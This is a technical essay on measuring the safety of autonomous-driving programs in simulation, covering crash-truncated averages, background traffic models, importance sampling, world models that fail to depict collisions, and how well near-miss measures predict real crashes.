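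The combined number also mixes how often a driver crashes with how much time it keeps in successful merges. A driver that kept exactly 2.4 seconds in all 100 merges, with no crashes, would get the same average as A. *Matching methods for truncation by death problems* (2021) makes this objection to composite outcomes in medicine, which mix a treatment's effect on survival with its effect on the outcome itself.

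Ranking the runs avoids the need to give a crash a numerical score. *Functional Loss and Mortality in Randomized Clinical Trials for Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* describes a method that gives the lowest rank to the first patient to die and the highest to the survivor with the best physical function. For driving, ranking crashes by impact speed would be better than ranking them by time, since an early crash is no worse than a late one.

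If a tester ranks two drivers on each merge separately, B beats A in 40 merges and ties in 60. But B wins only 20 merges against C, loses 20 and ties 60. Ranking puts a crash below every near miss but doesn't measure how much worse the crash is, so avoiding a crash counts for no more than keeping a wider margin.

### Using data up to impact

A tester can also keep the part of each failed run before the crash. *The estimands framework* calls this a while-alive strategy and notes that it can use either the last value before the event or the average up to that point.

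This works reasonably well for minimum TTC. TTC falls toward zero as a car approaches an impact, so a crash produces a very low reading. The result depends somewhat on how often the simulator saves data. With one reading per second and steady speeds, the last TTC reading before impact can be anywhere from 0 to 1 second. If those readings average 0.5 seconds, A's overall average is 2.6 seconds instead of 2.4.

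Including crashed runs in the average works badly for measures that accumulate over time. Say A's TTC in a hard merge falls steadily from 5 seconds to zero over 5 seconds. A spends 3 seconds below a 3-second threshold before it crashes. B's TTC falls at the same rate to 1.5 seconds and then takes 2.5 seconds to climb back above 3, so B spends 4 seconds below the threshold. A spends less time below the threshold only because the crash ended its run.

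Average speed has a similar problem. Shu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LA-RL*, tested several programs on HighwayEnv's highway task, which has no merge or roundabout. They report averages even for programs that never succeeded, so these averages must include the driving before each failure. Here are three of the programs in light traffic, with 100 one-minute runs each:

| Program | Success rate | TTC score | Average speed | Average distance |
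|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (image-style network) | 4% | 0.96 | 26.1 m/s | 558 m |
| SO-DM | 32% | 7.19 | 24.2 m/s | 584 m |
| LA-RL | 100% | 2.48 | 22.4 m/s | 1,322 m |

Shu and colleagues warn that average speed "only holds value when the success rate is high", because a low success rate usually means collisions. They mark the DQN's speed as potentially less meaningful. It was the fastest of the three while its runs lasted, but it covered less than half the distance LA-RL did.

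The same caution should apply to the TTC scores, though Shu and colleagues don't mark SO-DM's in this way. SO-DM's score is almost three times LA-RL's, even though SO-DM failed in 68 of 100 runs. Some of those failures may not be collisions, since a run also fails if the planner can't find a solution. Shu and colleagues infer that SO-DM followed other cars conservatively before its failures, which may well be true but doesn't make it the safer program.

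### Comparing matched scenarios

If both drivers face the same scenarios, a tester can compare them one scenario at a time. A and B both completed the 60 easy merges, each with a minimum TTC of 4 seconds. A's apparent advantage disappears in this comparison, so it came entirely from which runs were averaged.

The comparison is fair, but it still leaves out every merge in which A crashed, so a tester has to report those as well. Of the 100 merges, both drivers completed 60 and only B completed the other 40. There were no merges that only A completed or that both failed. These four counts fit on one line of a paper and would answer the question that KoMA's averages leave open.

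A simulator can start both drivers in the same position with the same traffic, whereas a patient in a typical medical trial receives only one treatment, and nobody can observe how that patient would have done with the other. The match is not always perfect, because background cars react to each driver and some software, such as Autoware.Universe, behaves differently when it repeats a scenario.

### Counting crashes as events

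Medical researchers can easily compare death rates between groups because every patient either died or didn't. *Analysis of randomised trials with long-term follow-up* notes that truncation by death is not a problem when death from any cause is the outcome. A tester can likewise treat a crash as the outcome, instead of trying to assign it a TTC, and compare A's crash rate of 40 percent of merges with B's rate of zero.

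Survival analysis also uses the time of each event, so it can show, for example, whether crashes happen on the ramp or shortly after the merge. But the result can mislead if testers count completed runs as having left the study early, because the usual survival curve treats those runs as still at risk of crashing. Suppose A completes its 60 easy merges after 10 seconds and crashes in its 40 hard ones after 12. If the tester counts the completed runs this way, only the 40 hard runs remain at 12 seconds, and all of them crash. The curve drops to zero, which implies that A always crashes.

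The correct figure is 40 percent, because a car that has completed its merge can no longer crash in it. Statisticians call completion a *competing event* and divide the number of crashes so far by all the runs that started. The resulting curve rises to 40 percent and stays there.

Crashes per second would also be misleading. If A took twice as long over its easy merges, its crashes per second would fall, even though it would still crash in the same 40 merges. Crashes per attempt is the better measure for a task with a fixed start and finish.

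Counting only crashes leaves out near misses. B would tie with a driver that kept 4 seconds of margin in every merge, even though B came within 1.5 seconds of a collision 40 times.

### Bounds for scenarios that both would complete

Matching isn't possible when two papers used different random scenarios or published only totals. Medical statisticians face the same problem in nearly every trial, and they handle it by comparing treatments among the *always-survivors*, the patients who would live under either treatment. *Identification and Estimation of Causal Effects with Outcomes Truncated by Death* (2016) traces this idea to Robins in 1986. The average difference between treatments within this group is called the survivor average causal effect. Researchers can't be certain which patients belong to the group, so they often calculate the range of effects that fits the data.

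Suppose a tester runs A on 100 merges and B on a different 100 from the same mix, without knowing which merges are easy. B completes all of its merges, so it would presumably complete any merge that A can. Both would then complete the 60 percent of merges that A can complete, and A's average over those is 4.0 seconds.

B's average in that group is uncertain, because the tester doesn't know which 60 of B's runs correspond to it. If they are B's 60 best, the average is 4.0 seconds. If they are its 60 worst, the group has 40 runs at 1.5 seconds and 20 at 4 seconds, which average 2.3. B's margin could therefore be equal to A's, as it actually is, or up to 1.7 seconds smaller.

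Extra assumptions can narrow it. *A unified framework for bounding causal effects* (2024) describes the two most common. The first is monotonicity, which here means that one driver can complete every scenario that the other can. Lee used it in 2009 to study how Job Corps, an American training programme, affected wages, which exist only for people who have jobs. The second is that the always-survivors do at least as well as everyone else. For driving, this means that B's margins are at least as wide in the merges that A could also complete as in those that A couldn't. B's average in the shared group would then be at least its overall average of 3.0 seconds, and the largest possible difference would shrink from 1.7 seconds to 1.0.

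Both assumptions can fail. A cautious driver may crash less in dense traffic but time out on short ramps that a bolder one handles, so each completes some merges that the other can't. If one driver completes 60 percent of merges and another 70 percent, the share that both would complete could be anywhere from 30 to 60 percent, which widens the bounds further.

Yang and Ding (2018) acknowledge that many such bounds are too wide to be useful. In *Using Survival Information in Truncation by Death Problems Without the Monotonicity Assumption*, they narrow the bounds by using more detailed information about when patients died. A driving tester could try something similar with the time or place of each crash, but information about the scenarios would probably help more. If the tester knew which merges were easy, they would see that A completes only those, and the range would shrink to a tie. The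 limits also need a margin of error because they come from a finite number of runs. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives a method for extending the range at both ends to account for this.

For most simulated tests, running both drivers on the same scenarios is easier than calculating bounds and gives a better answer. Bounds are mainly useful for checking a published claim. If a paper reports a higher success-only average for a driver with a much lower success rate, bounds show whether the missing runs could explain the entire difference.

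### Showing the whole distribution

A tester can avoid choosing a single value for a crash by reporting the share of runs that crashed or fell below each of several TTC thresholds.

| Driver | Crashed | Crashed or under 1 s | Crashed or under 2 s | Crashed or under 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| B | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| C | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

B is at least as good as A at every threshold, so B is the safer driver whatever value one puts on a crash.

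The choice between B and C depends on how one weighs crashes against near misses. C has fewer runs under 2 seconds, which is why it had the better average when crashes were scored as zero. But C crashes in one merge out of five, and few people would accept that in exchange for more room in the other merges.

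## How the simulated traffic and the choice of scenarios change the score

The comparisons so far assume that both drivers meet the same traffic. If a tester changes how the background cars behave, or which situations come up, a program's crash rate can change even though its driving hasn't.

### Cars that replay a recording

In some simulators, like the one in the self-play tests by Cornelisse and colleagues, background cars follow recorded tracks, so one may hit an ego vehicle that drives more slowly than the human it replaced.

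Replay can also make the ego vehicle's score too high. If a recorded driver slowed down to let the human driver in, the replayed car slows down at the same moment. An ego vehicle that arrives two seconds later then finds the gap left for the human driver.

The results in the table depend heavily on the car behind. The ego vehicle leaves the ramp at 20 m/s and accelerates at 2.5 m/s², and the car behind starts at 30 m/s except in the last row.

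| Car behind | Smallest gap that avoids a collision |
|---|---|
| Replays a recording at a steady 30 m/s | 20 m |
| Reacts after one second, then brakes at 6 m/s² | 12.1 m |
| Brakes at 6 m/s² at once | 5.9 m |
| Has already slowed to 25 m/s and brakes at once | 1.5 m |

A program that always pulls out 10 metres ahead of the next car would crash every time with the first two kinds of car and never with the other two.

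### Cars that follow a rule

Many simulators calculate each background car's acceleration with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which the Farama Foundation makes the default in HighwayEnv's merge task and also in its roundabout task. According to *The Intelligent-Driver Model and its Variants*, the inputs are the car's own speed, the gap to the car ahead and the difference in speed, and the output is an acceleration. The Farama Foundation's *Behavior* gives the formula:

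acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (d\*/d)²]

d\* = d₀ + T × v + v × Δv / (2√(a × b))

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its desired speed, d the distance to the car ahead and Δv the closing speed. On an empty road, the last term in the brackets disappears, and the car accelerates until it reaches v₀. With a car ahead, it brakes harder the further d falls below the desired distance d\*. HighwayEnv sets the comfortable acceleration a to 3 m/s², the comfortable braking b to 5 m/s², the standstill distance d₀ to 10 metres, the time gap T to 1.5 seconds and δ to 4.

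In the slow entry from the section on time to collision, the ego vehicle enters at 20 m/s, 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 m/s. If 30 m/s is also that car's desired speed, d\* is 94 metres and the formula gives braking of 42 m/s². HighwayEnv limits this to 6 m/s², which is still three times what the car needs to avoid a collision. The car also starts braking immediately, so a program can pull out into dangerously small gaps without a recorded collision.

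The same formula makes considerate merges look bad if the tester measures how hard the car behind brakes. Suppose the ego vehicle enters at 30 m/s, 35 metres ahead of a car travelling at the same speed. The headway is almost 1.2 seconds and the gap isn't closing, so no braking is needed to avoid a collision. But d\* is 55 metres, so the simulated driver brakes at the full 6 m/s². A human would more likely ease off the accelerator.

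For lane changes, HighwayEnv uses a second rule, called MOBIL. A car changes lane only if the new follower won't have to brake harder than a set limit and the change brings enough extra acceleration. A politeness coefficient sets how much the followers' gains and losses count. If a change increases the driver's acceleration by 1 m/s² but reduces the new follower's by 1.5 m/s², a driver with a politeness of 0 may change lanes, while one with a politeness of 1 counts a net loss of 0.5 m/s² and stays in its lane. HighwayEnv also includes aggressive and defensive drivers, so a tester can check whether a ranking stays the same when the traffic changes.

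### Cars that lost sight of each other

A July 2026 correction to HighwayEnv shows how a small detail of the background traffic can affect results. Both of HighwayEnv's driving rules depend on finding the nearest cars, but the old search stopped at the end of the current road segment. In the merge task, the main road's segments join at 230 and 310 metres, where the stretch shared with the ramp begins and ends.

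Suppose a background car doing 30 m/s is 12 metres behind one doing 20 m/s, and the slower car has just crossed a joint. If the follower brakes at 6 m/s² at once, it gains 8.3 metres on the slower car before their speeds match, so they don't collide. Under the old search, the follower doesn't react until it reaches the joint itself, 0.4 seconds later. By then the gap is only 8 metres, so the follower hits the slower car.

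The fault also affected lane changes. The Farama Foundation shows a case where merge-v1 detects a car behind on the previous segment but merge-v0 does not. If a car doesn't detect the one that would be behind it after a lane change, it can't check whether the change is safe.

Some of these errors end in a collision with the ego vehicle, and others can leave crashed cars in its path. On the Farama Foundation's *Intersection* page, the developer warns that background cars sometimes collide and block the road, and considers it reasonable for the ego vehicle to wait until the run ends. An update on the page attributes the problem to the faulty search. The label of such a run doesn't reflect how the ego vehicle drove, whichever definition of success the tester uses.

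A program might therefore have a lower collision rate in merge-v1 than in merge-v0 without driving any better. The two versions also produce different traffic from the same seed and the same actions, so a reader can't match their runs one by one. The version number doesn't mean the same thing in every task. In the intersection task, v1 is an unrelated variant with continuous controls, and v2 has the correction. Papers should report the full task name, the software version, and whether the search setting was changed by hand.

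### Cars that learn from recordings

A learned traffic model uses recordings of many drivers to predict what a driver would do next, so its cars can react to the ego vehicle and vary in how they react. Suppose nine in ten recorded drivers make room for a merging car. If the model always picks the most common response, every simulated car makes room, and a driving program that relies on this never crashes. That program would meet an uncooperative driver in a tenth of its merges if the model instead sampled responses at the rates found in the recordings.

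Crashes are too rare in most recordings for a model to learn how often they happen. *Part I* of the *Behavioral Safety Assessment* study adds them by simulating human error. At every time step, each simulated driver has a small chance of overlooking one of its six nearest neighbours for a while. The traffic otherwise behaves normally, but these lapses cause dangerous cut-ins, red-light running and conflicts at roundabouts.

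### Random traffic and hard cases

A tester also has to decide how often difficult situations come up. Suppose program A never crashes in easy merges and crashes in 30 percent of hard ones, while program B crashes in 4 percent of easy merges and 10 percent of hard ones.

| Share of hard merges | A's collision rate | B's collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.0% | 4.6% |
| 50% | 15.0% | 7.0% |

A looks safer in light traffic and B in heavy traffic. The ranking changes when one merge in six is hard. An overall rate from random traffic is meaningful only if the mix of easy and hard merges resembles that on the roads where the car will drive, and most benchmarks include no evidence that it does. Reporting the rates for easy and hard merges separately would let readers calculate an overall rate for their own mix.

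Random tests can also miss a fault that occurs only in a narrow range of conditions. In *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), Li, Sifakis and colleagues looked for such faults in four open-source autopilots: Apollo, Autoware and the ones supplied with the simulators CARLA and LGSVL. The versions they tested are now old, but the method is still useful.

In the merging test, the ego vehicle has to give way to a car arriving on a road with an 80 km/h limit, and another vehicle is somewhere ahead. Li, Sifakis and colleagues first work out how far away the arriving car must be for a safe merge:

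safe distance = braking distance of the arriving car + speed limit × time the ego vehicle needs to reach the merging point

For an Apollo car standing at the merging point, the time is zero and the safe distance is 59.5 metres. The test distances to the arriving car and to the vehicle ahead range from 0 to 320 metres in steps of 40, with smaller steps within any interval where the autopilot switches from waiting to going.

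With the vehicle ahead at least 90 metres away, Apollo behaved as follows from a standstill:

| Distance of the arriving car | Result |
|---|---|
| 85 m | waits |
| 90 m | drives into the side of the arriving car |
| 95 m | merges safely |

At 90 metres Apollo had ample room to merge, but it waited and then set off just as the other car reached the merging point. The original grid had points at 80 and 120 metres, so it would have missed this fault without the finer steps. If a tester drew both distances at random from the same range, at most 2.3 percent of tests would hit the fault, and a set of 100 tests would miss it entirely about one time in ten. However, the share of crashes in the finer grid is not a crash rate for the road, because the tester deliberately places many points where the autopilot is likely to fail.

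These tests also show that a cautious background car can prevent a collision when Apollo merges with too little room. When Apollo approached at 15 m/s, the safe distance was 103 metres, yet it usually merged without a collision when the arriving car was only 65 to 80 metres away. At that range, the arriving car had no time to move sideways within its lane and drive past Apollo, so it stopped and let Apollo in. When the arriving car was 90 to 150 metres away, it had enough room to pass, and Apollo nearly always let it go first. With a less accommodating driver, the test at 65 metres might well have ended in a crash.

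Some tests also failed without a collision. In Apollo's lane-change tests, for many combinations of distances, the software failed or the ego vehicle got stuck partway across and blocked the arriving car.

### Roundabout entries of adjustable difficulty

A tester can also generate new scenarios and control their difficulty. The method that Li, Temmen and colleagues published in May 2026 learns from drone recordings of one German roundabout. It generates a vehicle's path separately from its timing, so the tester can change when a car arrives without changing where it drives.

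The method first generates a circulating car and an entering car that doesn't yield, and shifts the circulating car's timing by up to 12 seconds either way until the two reach the entry at almost the same time. It then regenerates the entering car's timing, with the amount of yielding set by a number from 0 (none) to 1 (as much as the situation calls for).

The measure of difficulty is the margin, the smallest difference between the two cars' predicted arrival times. In scenarios where the margin was under 2 seconds without yielding, full yielding raised the average from 0.99 to 1.84 seconds. In easier scenarios, with margins between 2 and 4 seconds, the average rose only from 2.97 to 3.27 seconds, which makes sense because drivers there have less reason to give way. Intermediate levels of yielding generally gave margins in between, although in a small share of cases the margin fell.

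A tester could lower the setting step by step for a car already on the circle until the software starts to have collisions. That threshold would be more informative than a single collision rate and easier to compare between programs. Li, Temmen and colleagues haven't yet shown this with any driving software, and their method covers only yielding before the entry. The generated tracks are also complete before a test starts. Unless the tester regenerates them during the run, they, like recordings, won't react to a car that does something unexpected.

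### Importance sampling

Tests full of hard cases find faults quickly but exaggerate how often a car would crash on the road. *Importance sampling* corrects for this by giving each crash a weight:

weight = natural probability of the situation / probability in the test

Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens in 1 of 100,000 ordinary drives, and the tester makes it happen in 1 of 10 tests. Each crash that follows a cut-in then counts as 1/10,000 of a crash. If 50 of 1,000 tests end in such crashes, the weighted total is 0.005 crashes in 1,000 tests, or an estimated 5 per million drives. Ordinary testing would need about 10 million drives to produce the same 50 crashes.

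The gain applies only to the danger the tester has made more common. The other 900 or so tests have no cut-in, and each has a weight of about 1.1. A single crash among them would raise the estimate from 5 to over 1,100 per million. If none of them ends in a crash, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence only that the crash rate in such drives is below about 1 in 300. A low weighted rate is therefore convincing only if the tester has thought of all the important dangers or has run enough ordinary drives to find the rest.

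At each moment of a drive, the software in *Part I* identifies the background car that poses the greatest danger to the ego vehicle. It multiplies the natural probability of each action that car could take by the estimated chance of a crash. It then makes that car's dangerous actions more likely and leaves the rest of the traffic unchanged. The weights for successive moments multiply, so a run with two actions that are each 1,000 times more likely than in real traffic counts as a millionth of a run.

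The estimated chance of a crash is calculated using a model of a human driver in place of the software under test. If the software fails in a situation that humans handle easily, the method won't make that situation more common in the tests. The estimated crash rate is still correct on average, but it will vary more from one set of tests to the next.

### The Driving Intelligence Test

The October 2026 study *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* applies this method to the Autoware.Universe driving software in its Driving Intelligence Test. This test estimates a crash rate over whole trips, while the study's Behavioral Competency Test grades separate skills. The software drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track, with different traffic on every lap. The simulated track has three roundabouts,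 six junctions with traffic lights and a stretch of main road.

| Driver | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|
| Autoware.Universe, simulated | 3,010 |
| Human drivers, simulated | 2.93 |
| Human drivers, Michigan crash data | 3.00 |

Autoware.Universe crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as either real or simulated human drivers. The simulated drivers are the fairer comparison because they drove in the same environment as Autoware.Universe.

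The close match between simulated and real human drivers is weaker evidence of realism than it seems. *Part I* explains that the researchers repeatedly adjusted the probabilities of different human errors until the simulated crashes matched real statistics. The match therefore shows that the adjustment worked, but not that the model would predict the crash rate in a city whose data the researchers hadn't used, or that a simulated driver reacts realistically to an automated car. Liu and colleagues also report the spread of traffic density, speeds and waiting times at lights, but they have no real data to compare these with. Denser traffic would give the software more tight gaps to handle and would probably change the crash rate.

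None of this probably explains a thousandfold difference. Real crash statistics miss many minor bumps, for example, while a simulator can record every contact. But even if human drivers had ten unreported crashes for every reported one, the software would still crash about 90 times as often as they do.

At 3 crashes per thousand miles, 100,000 miles of ordinary simulation would produce about 300 crashes, so this verdict could have been reached without importance sampling. Importance sampling matters far more for software that drives about as well as a human, which would need 100 million miles to produce as many crashes.

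The long drives also exposed a fault at a small roundabout. When an entering car edged into the ego vehicle's path, Autoware.Universe planned a new route around it, hit an unknown error and stayed where it was. This happened only when the two cars were in a particular position relative to each other, so a short list of prepared scenarios could easily have missed it. Liu and colleagues reported the fault, and Autoware's developers fixed it.

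A fault like this barely changes a crash rate per mile, since a stuck car adds neither crashes nor miles. In another example, the software stopped in the middle of a junction on a green light because it expected a car facing a red light to keep going. Liu and colleagues leave the effects on traffic flow to future work, so the headline figure doesn't reflect the delay in either case.

### What the test leaves out

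As in the Behavioral Competency Test, Liu and colleagues bypassed perception and gave Autoware.Universe the exact positions of other road users. The crash rate therefore leaves out crashes that begin with a sensing error. At a roundabout, a real car may not detect a circulating vehicle until it emerges from behind another one. On a ramp, it may misjudge how fast the car behind is approaching. A car doing 30 m/s covers 15 metres in half a second, so even a short delay in detecting it can use up most of a gap. The full system would probably crash more often than the measured 3.01 times per thousand miles. HighwayEnv's default observations also contain exact positions and speeds, so they leave out the same errors.

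The study's track tests only partly fill this gap. Liu and colleagues drove a real car running Autoware.Universe around Mcity among virtual vehicles and again saw several kinds of crash, but they bypassed perception there too. They also tested a Tesla with Full Self-Driving 12.5.5, which used its own sensors to avoid a dummy car and a dummy child. It passed all ten cases, but that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 26 percent, and none of the cases was a merge or a roundabout.

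To include perception in a simulation, a tester has to generate what the car's sensors would pick up. Liu and colleagues suggest using simulation packages such as NVIDIA's Omniverse and Cosmos. Cosmos is a *world model*, a program that learns from data how scenes develop. A world model for driving can take a camera image and a planned path and generate video of what happens next.

### World models that avoid the crash

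World models trained on ordinary driving rarely generate collisions, even when one is about to happen. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (November 2026) tested three models on 100 dashcam scenes that ended in a crash. Each model received one image from shortly before the crash and the path the camera car took, but no information about what the other road users would do.

| World model | Collision generated, starting 0.5 s before a real crash | Collision generated in similar footage without a crash |
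|---|---|---|
| Vista | 9% | 2% |
| GEM | 12% | 2% |
| Model also trained on accident videos | 86% | 8% |

The outcome is nearly certain half a second before impact, so the difficulty of long forecasts doesn't explain the failures of Vista and GEM. The paper attributes them to training data in which nearly every dangerous situation ends safely. This scarcity of crashes has an effect similar to leaving crashes out of a safety average, but it changes the simulated world itself.

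The crash was missing from the two models' videos for several reasons. Most often, the camera car left the path it was supposed to follow, for example by slowing down. In other videos, the vehicles moved at the same speed, so the gap never closed, or the scene froze. Sometimes the other road user changed course or vanished. In one Vista video, a van disappeared just before a side collision would have happened.

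The third model had an advantage because its training included other videos from the same accident collection. The last column is some evidence that it doesn't merely associate such footage with crashes, although 8 percent of 50 clips is only four. No model generated a collision in more than one of 100 clips from an ordinary driving dataset.

The paper uses world models to help a car choose between possible paths, and the bias affected those choices. In trials with a pedestrian dummy, Vista's predictions led to the correct decision to brake in only 30 percent of the moments after the dummy started to cross, compared with 100 percent for the third model.

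A tester who used such a model to score driving programs could miss real differences between them. If one program really crashed in 10 percent of runs and another in 1 percent, and the rates in the table applied, the two would appear to crash in 2.7 and 2.1 percent of runs with Vista. With the third model, the figures would be 15.8 and 8.8 percent, which are too high but clearly different. Vista would shrink a difference of 9 percentage points to about 0.6, and the tester would need nearly 100 times as many runs to detect the smaller difference.

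## Whether near-miss scores predict real crashes

Near-miss indicators can stand in for crashes only if drivers who have more near misses also have more crashes.

### One scale from near miss to crash

Traffic engineers have studied near misses, which they call *traffic conflicts*, since the late 1960s. FHWA's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model (SSAM)*, a 2008 summary of the agency's research, defines a conflict as a situation in which two road users will probably collide unless one takes evasive action. Traditionally, trained observers stood at a junction and recorded each conflict.

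The underlying idea is that ordinary encounters, conflicts and crashes lie on a single scale of severity, with fewer events at each step up. Short gaps, high speeds and inattention cause both conflicts and crashes, so a place with more of the first should have more of the second. In symbols:

expected crashes = conflicts × chance that a conflict ends in a crash

A conflict count ranks two drivers correctly only if their conflicts are about equally likely to end in a crash. Suppose driver A has 200 conflicts, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance of ending in a crash, and driver B has 100, each with a 1 in 5,000 chance. B has half as many conflicts as A but twice as many expected crashes.

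### Simulated conflicts and insurance claims

Researchers have compared SSAM, the FHWA program that finds conflicts in simulated traffic, with crash records unusually thoroughly. For FHWA's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model and Validation* (2008), they modelled 83 four-way junctions with traffic lights in British Columbia. They simulated the morning peak with the program VISSIM, counted the conflicts and compared them with crash histories from insurance claims.

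Junctions with more simulated conflicts did tend to have more crashes. The rank correlation was 0.463, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation. The best-fitting curve was:

crashes per year = 0.119 × (conflicts per hour)^1.419

By this formula, halving the conflicts cuts crashes by 63 percent. The curve accounted for 41 percent of the variation in crashes between junctions. A formula that used only the daily traffic on the two roads, with no simulation, accounted for 68 percent. Traffic volume also did better for each type of crash:

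| Crash type | Rank correlation with simulated conflicts | Rank correlation with daily traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| Lane-change | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| Crossing | too few conflicts to test | 0.50 |

The comparison somewhat disadvantaged SSAM, because the simulations covered only the morning peak while the volume formula used traffic for the whole day. But some correlation between conflicts and crashes was inevitable, because both increase when more cars meet at a junction.

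A benchmark for driving programs gives every program the same traffic, so differences in traffic volume can't create a correlation between conflicts and crashes, and conflicts are useful only if they predict crashes after accounting for volume. The researchers tested this by listing the junctions with significantly more crashes than their traffic would suggest (20 of the 83) and those with significantly more conflicts (12). Only one junction was on both lists, although chance alone would produce an overlap of about three. The rank correlations between excess crashes and excess conflicts were 0.001 and 0.033, depending on how the researchers measured the excess. They considered the test poorly suited to its purpose, partly because crashes rose ever more steeply with traffic while conflicts levelled off. The result doesn't support the claim that conflicts add information about crashes beyond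 traffic volume, but it is only weak evidence against it.

The mismatch was largest for crossing conflicts, which made up 0.2 percent of simulated conflicts, while crossing crashes made up 20 percent of real crashes. One likely reason is that SSAM discarded conflicts with a post-encroachment time (PET) above 5 seconds. If a turning car braked sharply and then waited, the next car might not cross its path until much later, and SSAM would not count the near miss. The modellers had also added priority rules to stop simulated cars from driving through each other. At one sample junction, the full set of rules reduced crossing conflicts from 22 to 4.

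FHWA reports about 20,000 conflicts per crash overall, but the ratio was more than a hundred times as high for rear-end events as for crossing events. A driving program that eliminates ten rear-end conflicts but adds one crossing conflict could therefore have fewer conflicts and a higher crash risk.

### Roundabouts have many mild conflicts

Traffic engineers in Coimbra, Portugal, compared SSAM's conflict counts with standard accident formulas for three junction designs carrying the same traffic: a four-way junction with a priority road, the same junction split into two T-junctions, and a single-lane roundabout. The formulas predicted the fewest injury accidents at the roundabout, which agrees with studies of real junctions converted to roundabouts, where injury accidents fell by 46 percent. SSAM, however, counted more conflicts at the roundabout than at the four-way junction.

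The conflicts at the roundabout were milder, with an average speed difference between the cars of 4.4 m/s, compared with 6.5 m/s at the four-way junction. For traffic of 12,000 vehicles a day, the engineers estimated one injury accident per 25,000 to 30,000 conflicts at the four-way junction and one per 180,000 to 500,000 at the roundabout. A benchmark that pools near misses from roundabouts and other junctions therefore gives a roundabout conflict perhaps ten times too much weight as a predictor of injuries.

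The same engineers counted real conflicts for nine hours at each of four junctions, two of them roundabouts. The simulated counts were consistently lower but rose and fell with the observed ones over the day. The match was worst at the single-lane roundabout, where pedestrians on a crossing sometimes caused queues that reached back into the circle. The model had no pedestrians. This test shows that simulation can reproduce patterns of near misses, but it didn't use crash records.

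### Estimating crashes from the tail of near misses

Researchers can use *extreme value theory* to estimate the number of crashes from near misses. Hydrologists use the same mathematics to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels.

Suppose a tester records the smallest PET at a roundabout entry in each hour and reverses its sign, so that larger values are more dangerous. A PET of 2 seconds becomes −2, and a crash corresponds to 0. If each hour contains many encounters, its most dangerous value x approximately follows the *generalised extreme value distribution*:

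P(hourly maximum ≤ x) = exp{−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}

Here μ sets the typical level, σ the spread and ξ the shape of the tail. The chance of a crash in a given hour is the chance that the maximum reaches 0:

P(crash) = 1 − exp{−[1 − ξμ/σ]^(−1/ξ)}

Multiplying by the number of hours gives the expected number of crashes, counting at most one per hour. When ξ is zero, the term inside the braces becomes −exp(μ/σ). When ξ is negative, the tail has an end point, and if that point is below 0, the formula gives zero expected crashes.

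The answer depends heavily on ξ. In this example μ is −2 seconds, σ is 0.4 seconds and the entry is busy for 4,380 hours a year.

| ξ | Smallest PET in a typical hour | PET that one hour in ten falls below | Crashes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.85 s | 1.10 s | 29 |
| −0.1 | 1.86 s | 1.19 s | 4.3 |
| −0.2 | 1.86 s | 1.28 s | 0 |

The three curves are almost identical in a typical hour and differ by less than 0.2 seconds in the worst tenth of hours. A tester would need many hours of observation to tell them apart, but the crash rates they predict range from zero to one every two weeks.

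The method also assumes that traffic conditions stay stable, or that the model accounts for changes in them, and that crashes are extreme cases of the same process that produces near misses. The last assumption is the hardest to check. It fits crashes in which a driver slightly misjudges a gap, but a driver who never saw the other car is not an extreme case of one who saw it and cut in closely. Close cut-ins may therefore not help estimate how often drivers hit cars they never saw.

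In simulation, the background drivers' behavior can also cut off the tail of the distribution. If every driver brakes immediately, as in HighwayEnv, very small margins become rare, and the fitted ξ partly reflects the braking rule. Researchers are still developing the approach for real roads. For example, *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (2025) applies an extreme value model to near misses along a whole corridor.

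### Learning danger from recorded driving

Newer measures are learned from recorded driving. *Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale* (Jiao, Calvert and colleagues, 2026) introduced the generalised surrogate safety measure (GSSM), which is trained on ordinary driving without crash labels. It estimates how much space drivers normally leave in a given situation and treats unusually tight spacing as risky. A 10-metre gap may be normal in a slow queue but unusually short at motorway speed.

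What is unusual isn't always dangerous, though, and a common habit can be risky. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment*, therefore also use recorded crashes and near-crashes. Their program doesn't need a numerical risk for every moment, only pairs of moments in which one is more dangerous. It gets these pairs in three ways:

- A moment closer to impact is more dangerous than an earlier moment in the same event.
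- A moment from a crash or near-crash is more dangerous than one from normal driving.
- A moment becomes more dangerous if the gap shrinks or the closing speed rises while everything else stays the same.

The program gives each moment a score R and is trained so that the more dangerous of two moments scores higher. The assumed chance that moment i is more dangerous than moment j is 1/(1 + exp(R_j − R_i)), so a larger difference in scores means more confidence about which moment is more dangerous.

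Li, Zhong and colleagues trained the program on the 100-Car study, which recorded about 2 million miles of driving in the United States. They then tested it on crashes from SHRP2, a larger American study they had not used for training.

| Score | Correct warnings when catching 90% of crashes | Average warning time |
|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional TTC | 0% | 1.8 s |
| Time advantage | 76% | 0.8 s |
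| Emergency index | 70% | 2.1 s |
| GSSM | 94% | 2.6 s |
| Li, Zhong and colleagues' score | 94% | 6.0 s |

(Time advantage is the predicted time between two cars passing the same point, and the emergency index measures how much evasive action is needed. The warning time is the longest average at any setting where at least 90 percent of warnings are correct.)

The zero for time to collision (TTC) apparently means that no TTC threshold caught 90 percent of the crashes. Because TTC is calculated as if vehicles keep a constant speed, many crashes may not look like collision courses until very late.

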